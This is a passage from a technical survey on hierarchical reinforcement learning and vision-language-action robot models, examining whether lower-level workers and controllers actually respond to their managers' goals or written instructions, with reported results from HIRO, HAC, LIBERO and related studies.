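In the model trained on correctness alone, the worker ignored its command, z. The model gave nearly the same answer whatever z was, and its choice of arithmetic operators also barely changed. Extra attempts therefore added nothing, whereas five independent attempts, each with a 79.3% chance of success, would almost always include a correct one.

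With the bonus, different values of z led to different operators, so the model did respond to z. The pass@5 score is weaker evidence, because randomness alone could have produced a similar score. If all problems were equally hard, five independent attempts, each with a 39% chance of success, would succeed at least once in about 92% of cases, slightly more than the model achieved.

In the table, the responsive model succeeds 39% of the time with random commands, while the model that ignores z succeeds 79% of the time. A manager that always picked the best z could raise the responsive model's rate to about 90%. But until the manager chooses well enough to reach 79%, training for the responsiveness it needs makes the agent worse.

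The loss in accuracy was smaller on longer problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, training with both the correctness and information rewards raised Qwen 2.5-7B's pass@5 by 7.0%, compared with 3.8% for correctness alone, and did not reduce single-attempt accuracy. Shah and colleagues suggest that a model can change its written reasoning without changing its final answer, which is hardly possible in a three-token expression. They reported only runs in which correctness improved and the information reward was clearly above zero, so the results leave out failed runs. A smaller model, distilled from DeepSeek's R1, lost 9.8% with both rewards and gained 5.2% with correctness alone.

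### Goals that are distinct but useless

With two goals, the bonus reaches its maximum when the information is 1 bit. A robot can reach that maximum by twitching its left arm for one goal and its right arm for the other. The worker then responds perfectly to its goals, but no sequence of them will take the robot to the hallway. A reward for distinct behaviour must therefore be combined with something that makes the behaviour useful.

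Peng and colleagues used recordings of human movement for this purpose. They rewarded the humanoid for movements that resembled 187 motion clips and added a mutual-information bonus. To keep it responsive, they changed the latent vector several times within each training episode. They also added a penalty that compares the policy's action distributions under two random vectors in the same state:

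(KL(π(· | s, z₁) ‖ π(· | s, z₂)) / D(z₁, z₂) − 1)²

where D is the distance between the vectors. Different vectors should thus lead to different actions and similar vectors to similar ones. Of all the objectives here, this one comes closest to measuring worker response directly, though only one action at a time.

After this training, they kept the lower level unchanged and trained a new upper level for each task. The table gives the average return, scaled so that 1 is the maximum, for three of the five tasks: touching a target with the character's sword, walking to a location, and knocking over an object.

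| Training of the lower level | Touch | Walk | Knock over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither information bonus nor penalty | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Penalty only | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Information bonus only | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| No hierarchy, trained on the task from scratch | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The lower level could no longer adapt, so the upper level had to achieve everything through its commands. A low return is therefore better evidence of poor control than it would be in an agent that trains both levels together. Without the information bonus and the penalty, many random vectors produced the same behavior, standing idle. The bonus accounts for most of the improvement, and adding the penalty to it made little difference to returns.

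The penalty did affect switching between motions. Peng and colleagues gave the character one random vector for 150 to 200 steps and then another, and recorded which motions followed which. The full method produced about 10% of all possible transitions between clips, and fewer without the penalty. These tasks apparently did not need many transitions, though an operator who wanted to interrupt a movement might need them. Policies without a hierarchy got higher returns than those using the responsive lower level in four of the five tasks, though often with unnatural movements.

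An upper level with more commands to choose from can still lack the best one for its task. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, analysed skills that maximise the mutual information between the skill and the states it visits, assuming a finite number of states and exact optimisation. The objective selects only policies whose state visits differ most from the average. Each of these policies is the best one for some reward, but the set generally leaves out the best policy for some other rewards, however many skills the agent learns. Beyond a certain number, additional skills duplicate existing ones.

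The same analysis gives a reason to use such skills anyway. The average of the states they visit is the best starting point for adapting to an unknown reward, assuming the worst possible reward and an idealised adaptation procedure. This helps an agent that can keep learning, but it may not help an operator who needs the robot to go to the south hallway now, because every command may do something different without any of them leading there.

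## Goals that describe what the worker does instead of directing it

Several training methods fit the manager's goals to the worker's behaviour because the worker keeps changing while the manager learns. Fitting the goals this way may produce a manager like agent B's, whose goals are only places where the worker was going anyway.

### How HIRO rewrites old goals

HIRO, an agent built by Nachum and colleagues, learns from stored experience. Each of the manager's records contains a goal, the states and actions of the next c steps, and the reward. Reusing old records greatly reduces the practice needed, but the records go out of date. Suppose the manager once set the goal "five cells east" and the worker, not yet well trained, moved only three cells. The current worker would move all five, so the record links the goal to a result that the goal no longer produces.

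HIRO therefore replaces the goal before the manager learns from the record:

1. It collects ten candidates. One is the original goal, one is the displacement the worker actually achieved, and eight are random goals scattered around that displacement.
2. For each candidate, it computes what today's worker would have done in the recorded states and compares this with the recorded actions. Up to constants, the log probability of those actions is

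   −½ Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, gᵢ)‖²

   where aᵢ is the recorded action, μ is the worker's policy, and gᵢ is the candidate, updated for the movement so far.
3. It replaces the old goal with the candidate that has the highest score.

Suppose the old worker moved 0.6 cells in each of five steps. If the current worker would move 1.0 cells per step for "five cells east" and 0.6 for "three cells east", those goals score −0.4 and 0. The manager then learns from the record as if its goal had been "three cells east".

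Training without this correction worked quite well on the easier tasks, but the correction helped significantly on two harder ones, in which a four-legged robot must push a block aside or use it to cross a chasm. Nachum and colleagues also tried replacing each goal with a random one close to the achieved displacement, without comparing actions. That version succeeded in 56% of trials with the block and 1% with the chasm, compared with 92% and 66% for HIRO. The comparison with the worker's actions therefore seems to matter, which suggests that the worker responded differently to different goals. But the evidence is indirect, and the simpler version also drew its goals from a narrower range.

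### Hindsight and subgoal testing

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) presents *Hierarchical Actor-Critic* (HAC), which solves the same problem by training the manager as if its worker were already perfect. If the manager sets a goal five cells east and the worker ends up three cells east, HAC stores a record in which the goal was three cells east and the worker reached it. A perfect worker would have produced the same record, so it stays valid as the real worker improves. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018) replaces goals in the same way and points out that this lets the manager evaluate goals before the worker has fully learned to reach them.

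The worker has at most H attempts per goal, so the rewritten records only include places it reached within H attempts. The manager's value estimates for more distant places may be far too high, and nothing corrects them.

HAC therefore adds *subgoal testing*. For 30% of goals, the worker follows its current policy without exploration noise. If it misses the goal, the manager receives an extra record with the original goal and a reward of −H. The manager's ordinary reward is −1 for each goal that does not complete the task and 0 for the one that does, so −H is a large penalty.

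Levy and colleagues compared this with two alternatives in three-level agents. Without testing, the upper levels always learned to set goals that the level below could not reach in time, and the value estimates for those goals were high. Penalising every miss, even when exploration noise may have caused it, also did significantly worse. The researchers think this led the upper levels to set overly cautious goals, because noise is less likely to cause a miss when the goal is nearby.

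### How a goal can turn into a description

Suppose a worker ignores its goals and always goes to the east hallway from a certain junction. The manager sets "east" and "south" as the goal 50 times each, with H = 5 and 30% of the goals tested.

| Goal | What the worker does | What the manager learns from |
|---|---|---|
| "East", 50 times | Goes east 50 times | 50 records for "east" with the real result |
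| "South", 50 times | Goes east 50 times | 50 more records for "east" with the real result, and 15 for "south" with a reward of −5 |

The manager now has a hundred records of what follows "east" and only penalties for "south", so it settles on "east". At a junction where the worker always goes south, it would settle on "south". Its goals would vary with the situation and the worker would reach all of them, as in agent B, but the manager would have no influence over the worker.

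HIRO's correction would not reveal the problem either. If the worker ignores its goals, μ(sᵢ, gᵢ) is the same for all ten candidate goals, and so are their scores. The choice then carries no information about the worker, and nine of the ten candidates lie at or around the displacement that the worker achieved regardless of its goal. A worker that responds very weakly to its goals causes a similar problem, because HIRO picks the highest-scoring candidate however small its lead. Researchers could record the spread of the scores. A spread near zero would be a sign that the worker hardly distinguishes between these goals.

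Not every step of this argument has the same support:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| A worker that ignores goals gives every candidate the same score | Follows from HIRO's formula |
| Rewritten records name whatever place the worker reached | HAC's design |
| Penalties keep the manager from setting unreachable goals | HAC's design, supported by the comparison without testing |
| The manager settles on naming what the worker would do anyway | Inference |
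| The worker reaches its goals at a high rate although they have no influence | Follows if the manager does settle this way |

Neither the HIRO paper nor the HAC paper describes a manager whose goals only describe what the worker does. The closest case is the cautious upper levels that Levy and colleagues suspected, but a cautious goal can still direct a worker, as when a robot moves one cell south because its manager set that goal.

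The inference can also fail because real workers do not always do the same thing. If exploration noise occasionally takes the worker south, HAC writes records in which the manager set "south" as the goal and the worker reached it. If south is the shortcut to the task's goal, the manager may keep setting it even though the worker nearly always misses. Levy and colleagues expect rewritten records to outweigh penalties when a better worker could reach the goal, because HAC rewrites a record after every miss but penalises only tested ones. A worker that ignores its goals could therefore leave the manager with a low rate of reached goals instead of a high one.

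It is also less obvious why a worker in HIRO or HAC would ignore its goals, since it earns reward only for reaching them. The worker may ignore them because it has memorised the route. In HIRO's block-pushing task, the target is always in the same place. If the manager sets the goal "left" at the start of every episode, the worker can learn to go left from there whatever the goal is, and lose no reward. Once the worker had learned the route from the manager's goals, those goals would no longer influence it. This too is an inference, and random goals during training would make such memorising less likely.

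### Why fitting goals to the worker can help

Rewriting goals can make a worker more responsive to its goals if the method also rewrites the worker's own records. HAC gives the worker a second copy of its experience in which the goal is a place it actually reached. If the worker was aiming for the south hallway but drifted north, the copy records the same movements as a success at going north. These copies link different goals to different actions when the worker ends up in different places from the same starting point, so a policy that ignores the goal fits them badly. *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) uses both kinds of rewriting along with subgoal testing, and reports that all three are effective.

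The copies only help if the worker's experience is varied. A worker that always goes east gets copies about going east and learns nothing about going south. HAC's upper levels provide some variety by choosing 20% of their goals at random, except during testing.

Nachum and colleagues tried relabelling the past experience of HIRO's worker with randomly chosen goals. Learning was faster at first but soon levelled off. They suspect that the worker's task became harder because it had to satisfy almost any conceivable goal instead of only those the manager would set. An operator might want some of those other goals, so some of the added difficulty may be worth accepting.

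The same researchers also trained a worker on random goals for two million steps, froze it, and then trained only the manager. In a task of collecting apples and avoiding bombs, this method outperformed HIRO. The frozen worker had never been rewarded for collecting apples, so the manager could improve the score only through the goals it set. This is better evidence that the manager controls the worker than how often the worker reaches its goals, though it covers only one task. In the harder navigation tasks, freezing the worker hurt performance, which the researchers attribute to the worker's lack of practice with the movements that later stages require.

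A manager also has to know what its worker can do. In *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Manenti and Iannelli (2025) prove that a manager and a worker that learn together can converge if there are finitely many states and goals, exploration never stops, and the manager's learning steps become ever smaller relative to the worker's. The last condition lets the worker adapt to a manager that barely changes. The result is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which a leader makes the best choice given how a follower will respond, so on this account a manager leads partly by considering what its worker can do.

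However, being the leader in this sense does not guarantee that the manager influences the worker. The proof lets the designer choose almost any bounded reward for the worker. If that reward were the task reward alone, the worker's best policy could ignore the goals and respond the same way to all of them. All goals would then be equally good, whereas the proof assumes for simplicity that one is best. If the worker is rewarded for reaching goals, its best response does depend on the goal.

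### Training the manager on the worker's reward

Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, make the manager care directly about whether its worker succeeds. When a goal leads to a poor result, an ordinary manager cannot tell whether the goal was bad or the worker failed to reach it. Their manager maximises

task return + λ × worker's return

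where the worker's return measures how close it came to its goals, and λ sets the weight.

During training, the researchers connect the manager's output directly to the worker's input, so they can calculate how a small change in the goal would affect the worker's return. The added update to the manager is

∂g/∂θ · (∂r/∂g + ∂π/∂g · ∂Q/∂a)

Here θ stands for the manager's parameters, r for the worker's reward, π for the worker's policy and Q for its estimated return. The first term in the brackets moves the goal towards where the worker went. The second changes the goal so that the worker acts in a way that earns more reward. If the worker ignores its goal, ∂π/∂g is zero and only the first term remains. The bracketed part of the update then trains the manager to describe what the worker does, although the task return still affects the goals separately.

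Kreidieh and colleagues tested the method with ten random seeds on four tasks: the apple-collecting task, a maze, dribbling a ball with a two-legged robot, and preventing motorway traffic jams with automated cars. They set λ between 0.005 and 0.02. The best return was 4.10 on the apple task, compared with 3.04 when the manager learned from task reward alone, and 4,546 on the motorway, compared with 3,852. In the maze, the method made no difference for the easiest target but sped up learning for harder ones. It learned the ball task in half as many steps as HIRO.

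The worker's return rose as well. This would happen if the worker got better at following goals, or if the manager got better at choosing goals that match what the worker does. The higher task returns make it unlikely that the manager was only describing the worker's behaviour throughout training, because the worker had no task reward and had to learn the task through its goals. They do not show how much the finished worker still depended on those goals, since it could have memorised the behaviour.

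The researchers also varied λ in the apple-collecting task. Small values brought the worker closer to its goals, raising its return, but did not noticeably change the task return. Larger values slowed early learning but led to better final results. When λ was larger still, training slowed further or stopped, and the worker's return did not rise much. It should have risen if the manager were simply describing its worker, so complete deference does not seem to explain the failure.

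### When choosing achievable goals becomes deferring

Suppose that going south from a junction is worth 1.0 to the task and going east 0.8, but the worker is bad at going south, so its own returns are −10 for south and −1 for east. The cooperative manager values south at 1 − 10λ and east at 0.8 − λ, so it chooses south if λ is below about 0.022 and east above that.

A manager that chooses the goal "east" is deferring to the worker only if the worker would have gone east whatever the goal was. If the worker would have gone north when given "north", then "east" still directs it. But a manager that directs the worker can end up deferring to it. Once the manager stops choosing "south", the worker gets less practice at going south, which gives the manager even less reason to choose it.

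The rate of reached goals cannot separate these situations, because it leaves out what the worker would have done under another goal. A better measure for a goal g in state s is

P(reach g | s, do(g)) − P(reach g | s, do(g′))

where g′ is a goal somewhere else. Three invented cases show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Worker and requested place | Reached on request | Reached when the goal is elsewhere | Difference |
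|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores goals; always goes to this place | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Follows goals well; often passes this place anyway | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Follows goals poorly; never goes there otherwise | 40% | 0% | 40 points |

The worker with the highest rate of reached goals is the one its manager cannot influence.

To settle whether the manager can direct the worker in a given state, researchers can request a place that the worker can reach but would not otherwise go to. In a grid, they can confirm that the place is reachable by checking that a short enough path exists. For a robot, they can look for past episodes in which exploration noise took it there from a similar state within the time allowed. If the worker goes there much more often on request than under other goals, the manager can direct it in that state.

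A worker that misses its goal may still have responded to it. A robot sent south that turns south and falls over has responded, while one that walks to the east hallway as usual has not. HAC's subgoal testing already includes part of this procedure, switching off the worker's noise and checking whether it reaches the goal. But it does not check where the worker would have gone under a different goal, and the manager usually proposes goals close to those it already prefers. A manager that only proposes the worker's usual destinations would therefore pass nearly every time. Including some goals that the worker has reached only by accident would make the test much harder to pass for a manager that does not influence the worker.

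## Robot policies that ignore instructions or latent commands

A vision-language-action model (VLA) that takes written instructions is a worker whose goals are sentences. Most VLAs learn by imitation. People record demonstrations by steering a robot through a task, and training adjusts the model to match their actions. This training doesn't directly reward following the instruction. If the camera image is enough to predict the recorded action, the model can learn to ignore the instruction, just as a worker ignores goals that add no information beyond the state.

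### Why the recordings make instructions redundant

Write v for the image, ℓ for the instruction and a for the recorded action. The information that the instruction adds about the action, for someone who already has the image, is

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The mutual information between the instruction ℓ and the robot's action a, given the image v, is I(ℓ; a | v). It cannot exceed H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If people recorded only one task in each scene, the image identifies the task and this uncertainty is zero.

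Adding a few recordings of other tasks changes this only slightly. *When Vision Overrides Language* describes a test with a real robot arm and three identical cups, using 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one each for the left and right cups. The uncertainty about the instruction is 0.53 bits, compared with 1.58 bits if the three tasks were equally common. A model that always goes for the middle cup matches 20 of the 22 demonstrations.

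Even with balanced recordings, the instruction matters mostly at the start. Once the gripper is over the left cup, the image shows which task the robot is doing. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that all the images and actions in a demonstration share one sentence, so T frames have at least T times as much variety in images and actions as in language.

### Blank instructions

*When Vision Overrides Language* tested three VLAs with and without instructions on LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark. The models were OpenVLA-OFT (7 billion parameters), π0 (3 billion), and π0.5, an improved version of π0. The benchmark, rather than an upper level, supplies the instructions, so the results concern only a command-conditioned lower level. The table gives success rates in percent for LIBERO's four sets of tasks.

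| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Normal | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Blank | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0.5 | Normal | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| π0.5 | Blank | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |
| π0 | Normal | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| π0 | Blank | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |

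LIBERO-Goal is the exception because all ten of its tasks take place in the same scene. The models can't tell the task from the image, so they had to learn to use the instruction. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 succeed about 10% of the time, the same rate a robot would achieve by always doing the same task. OpenVLA-OFT learned all four sets together, so a single model depends on instructions in one set and hardly needs them in another. Whether a model uses its instructions therefore seems to depend heavily on the recordings.

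π0 appears to rely on language much more than the other two. But a blank instruction is also an unfamiliar input, and π0 may have failed because the blank disrupted its behaviour in general. Giving the model a different instruction avoids this problem.

### Different instructions in familiar scenes

The researchers built LIBERO-CF for this purpose. It uses LIBERO's scenes but gives the robot different tasks that are possible in them, such as picking up an object that was only part of the background in training. It has 50 such tasks, with 50 trials each. They recorded whether the gripper touched the named object, whether it touched the object from the original training task, and which task the robot completed.

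| Model | Touched the named object | Touched the training task's object | Completed the named task | Completed the training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

π0 touched the named object about as often as π0.5 did, so its collapse on blank instructions did not mean that it follows new ones better. The averages also hide large differences between kinds of instruction. π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of trials in the set on spatial language but in only 6.0% of trials in the set that asked for different objects.

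The instructions do have some influence. When π0.5 received its training instruction, its grasps clustered tightly around the familiar object. With a new instruction, they spread over both the familiar object and the one the instruction named. With no instruction, they were again mostly around the familiar object.

In another test, the researchers removed the training task's object from the scenes in the spatial set. The average rate of touching the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and the success rate rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The robots were therefore physically able to do many of the tasks they had failed. The test is weaker evidence that they followed the instruction once the object was gone, because a robot that ignores language is also more likely to touch the right object by accident when there is one fewer in the scene.

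The real arm behaved similarly with the three cups. π0.5 reached for the middle cup in eight of ten trials when told to pick up the left one, and in seven of ten when told to pick up the right one. With three drink cans and the same ratio of demonstrations, however, it reached for the correct can in 19 of 20 trials with the less familiar instructions. Unbalanced demonstrations thus don't always make a model ignore language. Earlier training on other data may have taught the model the names of drinks better than positions on a table.

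In longer tasks, the robot arm could go beyond its instructions, a failure that would matter to an overseer. After learning to put an apple on a tray and then a banana, it often added the banana even when the instruction mentioned only the apple.

### Words that set off a movement

A model can also respond strongly to its instruction without finding the object the instruction names. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) rearranged scenes so that familiar pairings of words and positions no longer held. GR00T-N1.6 headed for the correct target in 100% of trials when the instruction gave a position and in 5% when it gave a colour. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the colour word had a consistent effect, usually the wrong one. According to the paper, "red" had become a signal to move down, wherever the red object was.

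The word has a lot of influence, but an operator who wants the red object will rarely get it. The test changes the instruction given to the whole model, so it doesn't show what passes between GR00T's slow and fast parts.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* describes a similar shortcut, in which the instruction selects a familiar trajectory or location and the camera image only adapts the movement to the scene. Such a model would stop working if given a blank instruction, and this failure could be mistaken for proof that it understands language. *LA4VLA* (2026) instead tests the effect of the image. It keeps a simple instruction, such as moving an object to the left, and removes the image, replaces it with an unrelated one, or makes it conflict with the instruction. If the direction of movement changes with the image, the model may be relying on the image to determine where to go.

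Xu and colleagues use the LIBERO-PRO benchmark to compare the two kinds of failure. One part swaps the positions of objects but keeps the instruction, so a memorised trajectory fails. The other keeps the scene but changes the instruction to name a different object, so a model that ignores the instruction fails. The table averages their results over four sets of tasks.

| Model | Objects swapped | Different object named |
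|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT, best version | 27% | 28% |

LangForce trains a model to increase the mutual information between instructions and actions. It did much better than π0.5 when the instruction changed but worse when the layout changed. Xu and colleagues suggest that it may rely on language so heavily that it neglects what the camera shows.

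### Giving the instruction more weight

*When Vision Overrides Language* proposes a correction that works while the robot is running, called *counterfactual action guidance*. It computes two actions, one from the image and the instruction and one from the image alone, and exaggerates the difference:

a = a_image + ω (a_both − a_image)

At ω = 1 this is the model's ordinary action. Suppose the familiar object is on the left and the one named in the instruction is on the right. The arm would move 10 cm left given the image alone and 6 cm left given the instruction as well, so the instruction shifts the action 4 cm to the right. At ω = 1.5 the arm moves 4 cm left, and at ω = 3 it moves 2 cm right. If the instruction doesn't change the action, there is no shift to amplify, so the guidance has no effect at any ω.

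Nothing guarantees that the exaggerated movement ends at the named object. The researchers found that too large an ω made the robot's movements less accurate, and they settled on 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3.0 for OpenVLA-OFT. The action from the image alone can come from the same model with a blank instruction or from a second model trained without instructions. The second model usually gave better results on LIBERO-CF:

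| Model | Completed the named task | Completed the training task instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% → 2.1% | 78.6% → 41.0% |
| π0 | 9.6% → 10.4% | 45.0% → 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% → 21.7% | 60.9% → 36.2% |

The guidance reduced completions of the wrong task much more than it increased completions of the right one. For π0.5, the rate of wrong completions fell by 24.7 percentage points, while the rate of right ones rose by 8.5. An operator may still prefer that a robot fail rather than carry out a different task.

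On the real arm, the guidance raised the rate of touching the named object by 9.4 points and success by 17.2 points on average. It could not supply a missing skill, however, and with no demonstrations of picking up the left cup, the robot never succeeded in ten trials, with or without guidance. With two demonstrations, it succeeded four times without guidance and eight times with it. Running a second model nearly doubled memory use and raised the time per batch of 15 movements from 80 to 133 milliseconds.

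*Seeing Is Not Reaching* further objects that if the instruction merely selects a memorised trajectory, strengthening the instruction's influence also strengthens the wrong movement. Its own method tries to amplify only the part of that influence that works by locating the object in the image.

Changing the training can make the problem worse or better. The guidance method uses a version of π0.5 fine-tuned with randomly omitted instructions, so that a single model can predict actions with and without an instruction. On the spatial set, the system combining these predictions touched the named object in 9.5% of trials, compared with 39.3% for the original model. Each omitted instruction adds a training example in which the model has to predict the action from the image alone.

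Xu and colleagues also train without instructions, but only at first. In many VLAs, a separate network with random initial weights, called an *action expert*, produces the movements. They argue that the action expert quickly learns the visual shortcut and that its training signals then damage the larger model's language abilities. In their method, APT, the action expert first learns movements from images alone while the larger model stays fixed. They then add the instructions and new layers to process them, and train everything together.

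In a pick-and-place test with randomised layouts, training in two stages rather than one raised the same architecture's success rate from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar objects and from 66% to 92% with unfamiliar containers. The order of the stages seems to matter. By the second stage, the action expert can already produce movements, and the instruction can help it choose between them. Randomly omitting the instruction keeps rewarding actions chosen without language until training ends.

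### Latent commands that repeat the instruction

A VLA in a full hierarchy receives its commands from an upper model, and these commands can add to the original instruction or merely repeat it. *OpenHelix* reports experiments with a dual-system VLA whose upper model is the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. LLaVA computes a latent vector from a camera image and the instruction. The lower level, 3D Diffuser Actor, combines this vector with a three-dimensional view of the scene and the state of the arm. The upper model replaces the policy's own text encoder, so the instruction reaches the lower level only through the vector.

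The researchers varied how often the upper model ran while objects moved around the simulated scene. Running it once every 60 steps instead of at every step made little difference. No task lasted more than 60 steps, so at the slower rate the upper model gave only one command per task.

To find out why, *OpenHelix* compared the vector with the vectors for individual words while a blue block moved to the left. The closest words mostly named the target object, the action and the spatial relation in the instruction. The vector stayed closer to "right" than to "left" throughout, and it hardly changed as the scene changed. The paper concludes that the upper model "merely transmits the semantics of the instructions". This comparison could miss visual information that doesn't resemble any word, but the result fits the small effect of running the upper model more often.

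This system's command lost some of its variation, since it differed between instructions but hardly changed in response to events during a task. This does not show that the lower level ignored the command. The main results come from CALVIN, a benchmark that gives the robot five tasks in a row. The table shows the average number completed.

| System | Standard instructions | Reworded instructions |
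|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 3.27 | 1.42 |
| With the upper model | 3.30 | 1.72 |
| With an auxiliary loss, upper model every 10 steps | 3.45 | 2.26 |
| With an auxiliary loss, upper model every 60 steps | 3.44 | 2.20 |

When the policy runs alone, it presumably still reads the instruction through its own text encoder, so the first two rows compare two ways of encoding a sentence. They do not establish that the upper model is useless on standard instructions, and they cannot show how the lower level would behave without any command. The larger difference on reworded instructions suggests that the upper model mainly contributed a better understanding of language.

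Another test, on 100 sequences, removed the image from the upper model's input, and the average fell from 3.45 tasks to 1.77. The lower level still had its own view of the scene and only the vector had changed, so this is strong evidence that the vector has some effect on the lower level. *OpenHelix* also takes the drop as a sign that the upper model had been using its vision, but that is less certain. The policy alone gets no visual information from its text encoder and still completed 3.27 tasks, so a command without visual information can be good enough. The drop may have occurred because LLaVA produces a worse vector when it has no image.

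The auxiliary loss requires the vector to predict the arm's upcoming positions, rotations and gripper opening, which is hard to do from the instruction alone. It raised the average from 3.45 to 4.01 in the smaller test, and in the full test it helped most with reworded instructions. The researchers attribute the gain to visual information that the vector had previously lacked. Even with this loss, running the upper model once per task worked almost as well as running it every ten steps. One good vector may be enough for a task of at most 60 steps. Testing whether an operator could redirect the arm halfway through a task would require replacing the vector at that point with one for a different task.

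### When the lower level cannot read the instruction

The commands matter more in Wei, Zhong and colleagues' *Libra-VLA* (2026), another full hierarchy. Its planner receives the instruction and sends a rough movement for each upcoming step. A refiner with its own camera encoder makes these movements precise but does not receive the instruction. The planner assigns each component of a movement to one of N equal ranges, so with N = 2 it specifies only whether the component is positive or negative.

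| Ranges per component | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.0% | 38.6% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 98.0% |

With only two ranges, the robot still succeeded where the scene identifies the task, but it failed most of the time on LIBERO-Goal, where the refiner depends on the planner for that information. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of information in such a coarse command. An average over all of LIBERO would have understated how much the command matters, because the image is enough for the refiner in most of the benchmark.

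The researchers also added an extra camera encoder to a one-level version of the model. Its success rate fell from 86.0% to 69.2% on LIBERO-Goal, which they attribute to visual shortcuts, but rose from 76.0% to 89.4% on the long tasks. Extra visual input can thus improve a robot's movements while weakening its use of the instruction.

Running the planner every 25 steps instead of every 10 had a small effect, again mainly on LIBERO-Goal, where success fell from 98.0% to 92.0%. Success on the other three sets changed by less than one point. More recent commands seem to help when the refiner needs them to identify the task. But a planner that runs less often also has to predict further ahead, so its commands may have been less accurate as well as older.

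### Plans in words and plans in pictures

When a plan is in words, the lower level still has to find the objects it mentions, whereas a plan marked on the image already shows where they are. *VLA-OS* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared language plans with two kinds of visual plan. One gave the image positions of the relevant objects, the gripper's path and the place to act on, and the other was a picture of the scene a few steps ahead. The visual plans generally led to better performance and generalisation, and were easier for the lower level to carry out.

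*VLA-OS* also compared one-level models, single networks that both plan and act, and hierarchies of two separate networks. The hierarchies matched or beat the others on most measures, including generalisation to changed conditions, but were slower to train and run. On LIBERO, learning the movements was harder than learning to plan, whichever form the plan took.

These results do not show how much the plans control the robot. The lower level also receives camera images and an encoding of the instruction. Xie and colleagues' executor had similar inputs and almost completely ignored its target positions. To show that visual plans direct the robot more than language plans do, Gao and colleagues would have to mark a different object in the plan and check whether the arm moves to that object.

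### Fine-tuning can make a controller harder to direct

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, June 2026) studies full hierarchies that use sentences as commands. The planner is a vision-language model, and the controller is a vision-language-action model (VLA) that carries out each sentence. The researchers use the options framework, in which the planner is the policy over options and the controller is the sub-policy. They choose the termination rule by hand, so it cannot drift during training.

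The main tests used a simulated two-armed robot, with 200 trials per task. Short tasks required moving an object once, while long tasks required two or more movements. Reasoning tasks used indirect descriptions, such as "the sourest fruit".

| Controller | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 63.4% | 41.3% | 66.9% |
| The same, fine-tuned on demonstrations from the simulator | 54.6% | 7.5% | 43.0% |
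| 3 billion parameters | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |

The controller fine-tuned on demonstrations from the test environment unexpectedly did worse everywhere and almost always failed the long tasks. Weaker skill on single steps probably doesn't fully explain this. If the two steps of a long task succeeded independently, a success rate of 63.4% per step would give about 40% for both, close to the 41.3% in the table. The fine-tuned controller's rate of 54.6% per step would give about 30%, four times the rate it achieved.

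Hu and colleagues think that fine-tuning made the controller worse at following instructions, including slightly reworded ones. A planner writes its own instructions, so its controller must handle unfamiliar wording. The fine-tuned controller may also have struggled with scenes that an earlier step had left messy, and these success rates cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

A second experiment comes closer to testing this directly. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on a single instruction and put it under a Qwen3-VL planner in tasks adapted from LIBERO. Success fell from 73.3% to 32.0%, with standard errors below four percentage points. The researchers report that the policy had become less responsive to other instructions. Fine-tuning a controller on one task may therefore remove the planner's means of directing it.

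Hu and colleagues also compared their hierarchies with the same controller following the task instruction directly. On long tasks, the controller alone succeeded in 25.3% of trials, a simple hierarchy in 40.6% and the best hierarchy in 67.1%. Since the controller was the same, the gains had to come from the commands and their timing. This comparison is better evidence of upper-level influence than the policy-alone comparison in *OpenHelix*, which also changed how the instruction was encoded. The best simulated hierarchy received exact contact information from the simulator. On a real robot without this information, the controller alone placed 3 of 15 fruits correctly, the simple hierarchy 9 and the best one 12.

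The timing of commands clearly affected success on the long tasks. Success was 52.4% when the planner took over every eight seconds, 57.4% when it waited for a detector to report that the controller had finished, and 43.5% when it estimated the duration in advance. The detector used information from the simulator, but randomly reversing 10% of its decisions did not reduce success. At higher error rates, false reports of completion reduced success much more than missed completions did, because the planner moved on before the controller had finished.

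Finally, Hu and colleagues replaced the learned controller with a script that almost perfectly carried out any command it could parse and otherwise did nothing. With the full planning setup, the robot completed about 95% of difficult long tasks. Removing parts of that setup, such as the scene description or the memory of earlier steps, could reduce success to nearly zero. A vision-language-action model can sometimes make up for a poor command when the scene is familiar, but the script could not because it acted only on commands.

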